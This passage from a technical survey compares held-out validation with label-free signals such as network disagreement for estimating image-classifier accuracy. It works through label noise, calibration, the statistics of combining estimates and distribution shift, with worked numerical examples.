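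Held-out accuracy can rank networks in the wrong order when labelling mistakes depend on the image. Suppose 20 of 100 held-out photographs are blurry cats, and the labellers mark 8 of them as dogs but make no other mistakes. Network A classifies all 20 blurry cats and 70 of the other images correctly, so its true accuracy is 90%. Network B calls every blurry cat a dog and classifies 78 of the other images correctly, so its true accuracy is 78%. Measured against the recorded labels, A scores 82% and B scores 86%, even though only 8% of the labels are wrong.

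Toner and Storkey proved that uniform random flips below the threshold are the only label noise under which noisy accuracy ranks models in the same order as clean accuracy for every dataset and every set of models. For noise that depends on the true class, *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves the weaker result that a classifier with the highest possible accuracy on noisy data also has the highest possible accuracy on clean data, provided the correct label remains the most common. But a validation set is used to choose among the epochs of one run, and it is possible that none of them is close to the best possible classifier. In one of Toner and Storkey's tests, where 42% of the labels were wrong in a systematic way, choosing the depth of a decision tree by noisy accuracy lowered its accuracy by 18 points.

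Neural networks did much better. Toner and Storkey used noisy and clean validation accuracy to decide when to stop training on ten noisy datasets with six losses each. The two methods gave matching test accuracy in 93% of the 60 combinations, including most of those with systematic noise. They count a match whenever the uncertainty intervals from three runs overlap, which is lenient. In one combination, 53.9% counts as matching 75.1% because the spread over its three runs was 27.9 points. They could not explain why networks do so well. On CIFAR-10 with systematic noise, training to the end beat both kinds of stopping for all six losses, so the problem there was the rule of waiting ten epochs, not the noisy validation labels.

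Labelling mistakes can also affect training signals. If annotators consistently label blurry cats as dogs, the gradients of those examples agree with one another, so a rule based on conflict between gradients has little to detect.

### Estimates from unlabelled images

The rate at which two trained networks disagree on unlabelled images can partly replace labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, measured this rate for pairs of networks with the same settings. Earlier work by Nakkiran and Bansal had found that this rate nearly equals the test error if the networks train on separate datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that it stays close even if they train on the same data. For ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 100 networks:

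| Difference between the two networks | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training data only | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5 | 30.2 |

The near-equality is surprising, because two networks with an error of 33.7% could in principle disagree on anything from 0% to 67.4% of the images. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error on average if the votes of many such networks are calibrated, meaning that a class with 80% of the votes is correct 80% of the time. For example, two random networks disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the images that 80% of the networks call a cat and 20% call a dog. If 80% of these images are cats and the rest are dogs, a random network is wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If only 60% are cats, the error is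 44%, so the 32% disagreement underestimates it. In the extreme case, all the networks make the same mistake and never disagree.

The method assumes calibration, which has held for ordinary image classifiers but can't be checked without labels. When the gap is 3 points, as in the table for networks with different starting weights, the estimate is no more accurate than one from about 160 labelled images, and the second network doubles the amount of training. The method also ranks similar networks less well. R-squared was generally above 0.85 over all the networks, but it fell to around 0.7 among those that all used data augmentation or all did without it.

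*Bound to Disagree* uses the disagreement between two models to put a guaranteed limit on a network's error. Whenever the network is wrong, either the second model is wrong too or the two disagree, so the network's error is at most the second model's error plus the disagreement rate. If theory limits the second model's error to 10% and the two disagree on 3% of images, the network's error is at most 13%, apart from a correction for sampling. The limit on the second model's error can come from the training data, for example when that model depends on so few training examples that the rest serve as a test set. The method works only if a simple enough model can imitate the network closely.

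### Turning a signal into a percentage

Unlike most training signals, disagreement gives an error rate directly. To convert a gradient cosine of 0.05 or a summed loss of 5.1 into an accuracy, someone must first calibrate the signal by measuring the accuracy of some networks and fitting a curve. Sahu and colleagues, for example, fitted a model that predicts validation accuracy from training accuracy and the Benford correlation. The two inputs together reached a Spearman correlation of 0.774 with validation accuracy, compared with 0.627 for the Benford correlation alone, but fitting the model required validation labels.

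A calibration also applies only where the relation between signal and accuracy stays the same. For example, Naik and colleagues' CIFAR-10 predictor had an average error of 31.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. Testing a network on a single labelled image, then estimating its accuracy as 100% if it got the image right and 0% if it didn't, would give an average error of 20 points for a network with the median accuracy there, 88.6%.

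An engineer who has labels to calibrate a signal could also use them to score each network directly, and can combine the two estimates. If the signal is as precise as 135 held-out images and its errors are independent of the sampling errors, combining it with a held-out set of 500 gives the precision of about 635 images. This reduces the standard error by 11% compared with the held-out set alone. The signal helps less when the held-out set is larger. With 10,000 images, it reduces the standard error by less than 1%.

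### When each is the better choice

A training signal is better than held-out data when labels are scarce and the decision doesn't require an accuracy figure. The clearest case is deciding when to stop training, as Mahsereci and colleagues did with 200 breast-cancer examples. Signals also help engineers stop bad runs early during a large sweep, when they have a collection of similar finished runs. Some signals identify individual examples that are probably mislabelled, which a held-out score cannot do.

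If a project has tens of thousands of reasonably labelled examples, holding out a few thousand reduces accuracy only a little and gives an estimate of test accuracy with a known margin of error. Retraining on all the data afterwards recovers most of the lost accuracy.

Neither a held-out set nor a training signal measures accuracy on data from a different source. A held-out set of daytime photographs measures accuracy only on daytime photographs, and a training signal computed from daytime photographs has the same limit. Stopping training with GWA gave accuracy on CIFAR-10-C that was 0.55 points higher on average than stopping with a 10% validation set, but the GWA networks had also trained on more images.

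If only the mix of images changes, reweighting the held-out results can correct for it. Suppose a network is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 70% of night ones, and the held-out set is 80% daytime, for an overall accuracy of 90%. If the images in use are half daytime and half night, the reweighted estimate is 82.5%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this method needs labelled reference data and assumes that images with the same features still have the same labels. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees on error under distribution shift include a term that generally cannot be estimated without labels from the new source.

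Disagreement between networks can still predict test error when the test images come from a different source than the training images. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues took ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on one style of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on another style showing the same seven classes. Disagreement roughly matched the error for nine of the twelve combinations of styles. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates from a network's own outputs get worse under such changes because the changes amplify the network's biases. Its method combines the network's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, weighted by confidence, and measures how often the network agrees with the combined prediction. This improved on earlier methods across many datasets, but it relies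 on the general-purpose model being accurate on the new images.

Labelling a few images from the new source measures accuracy directly, and the standard error formula gives the number needed. If accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%, an estimate from 100 labelled images has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect the drop. Detecting a fall from 80% to 78% with the same confidence would take about 10,000 images.
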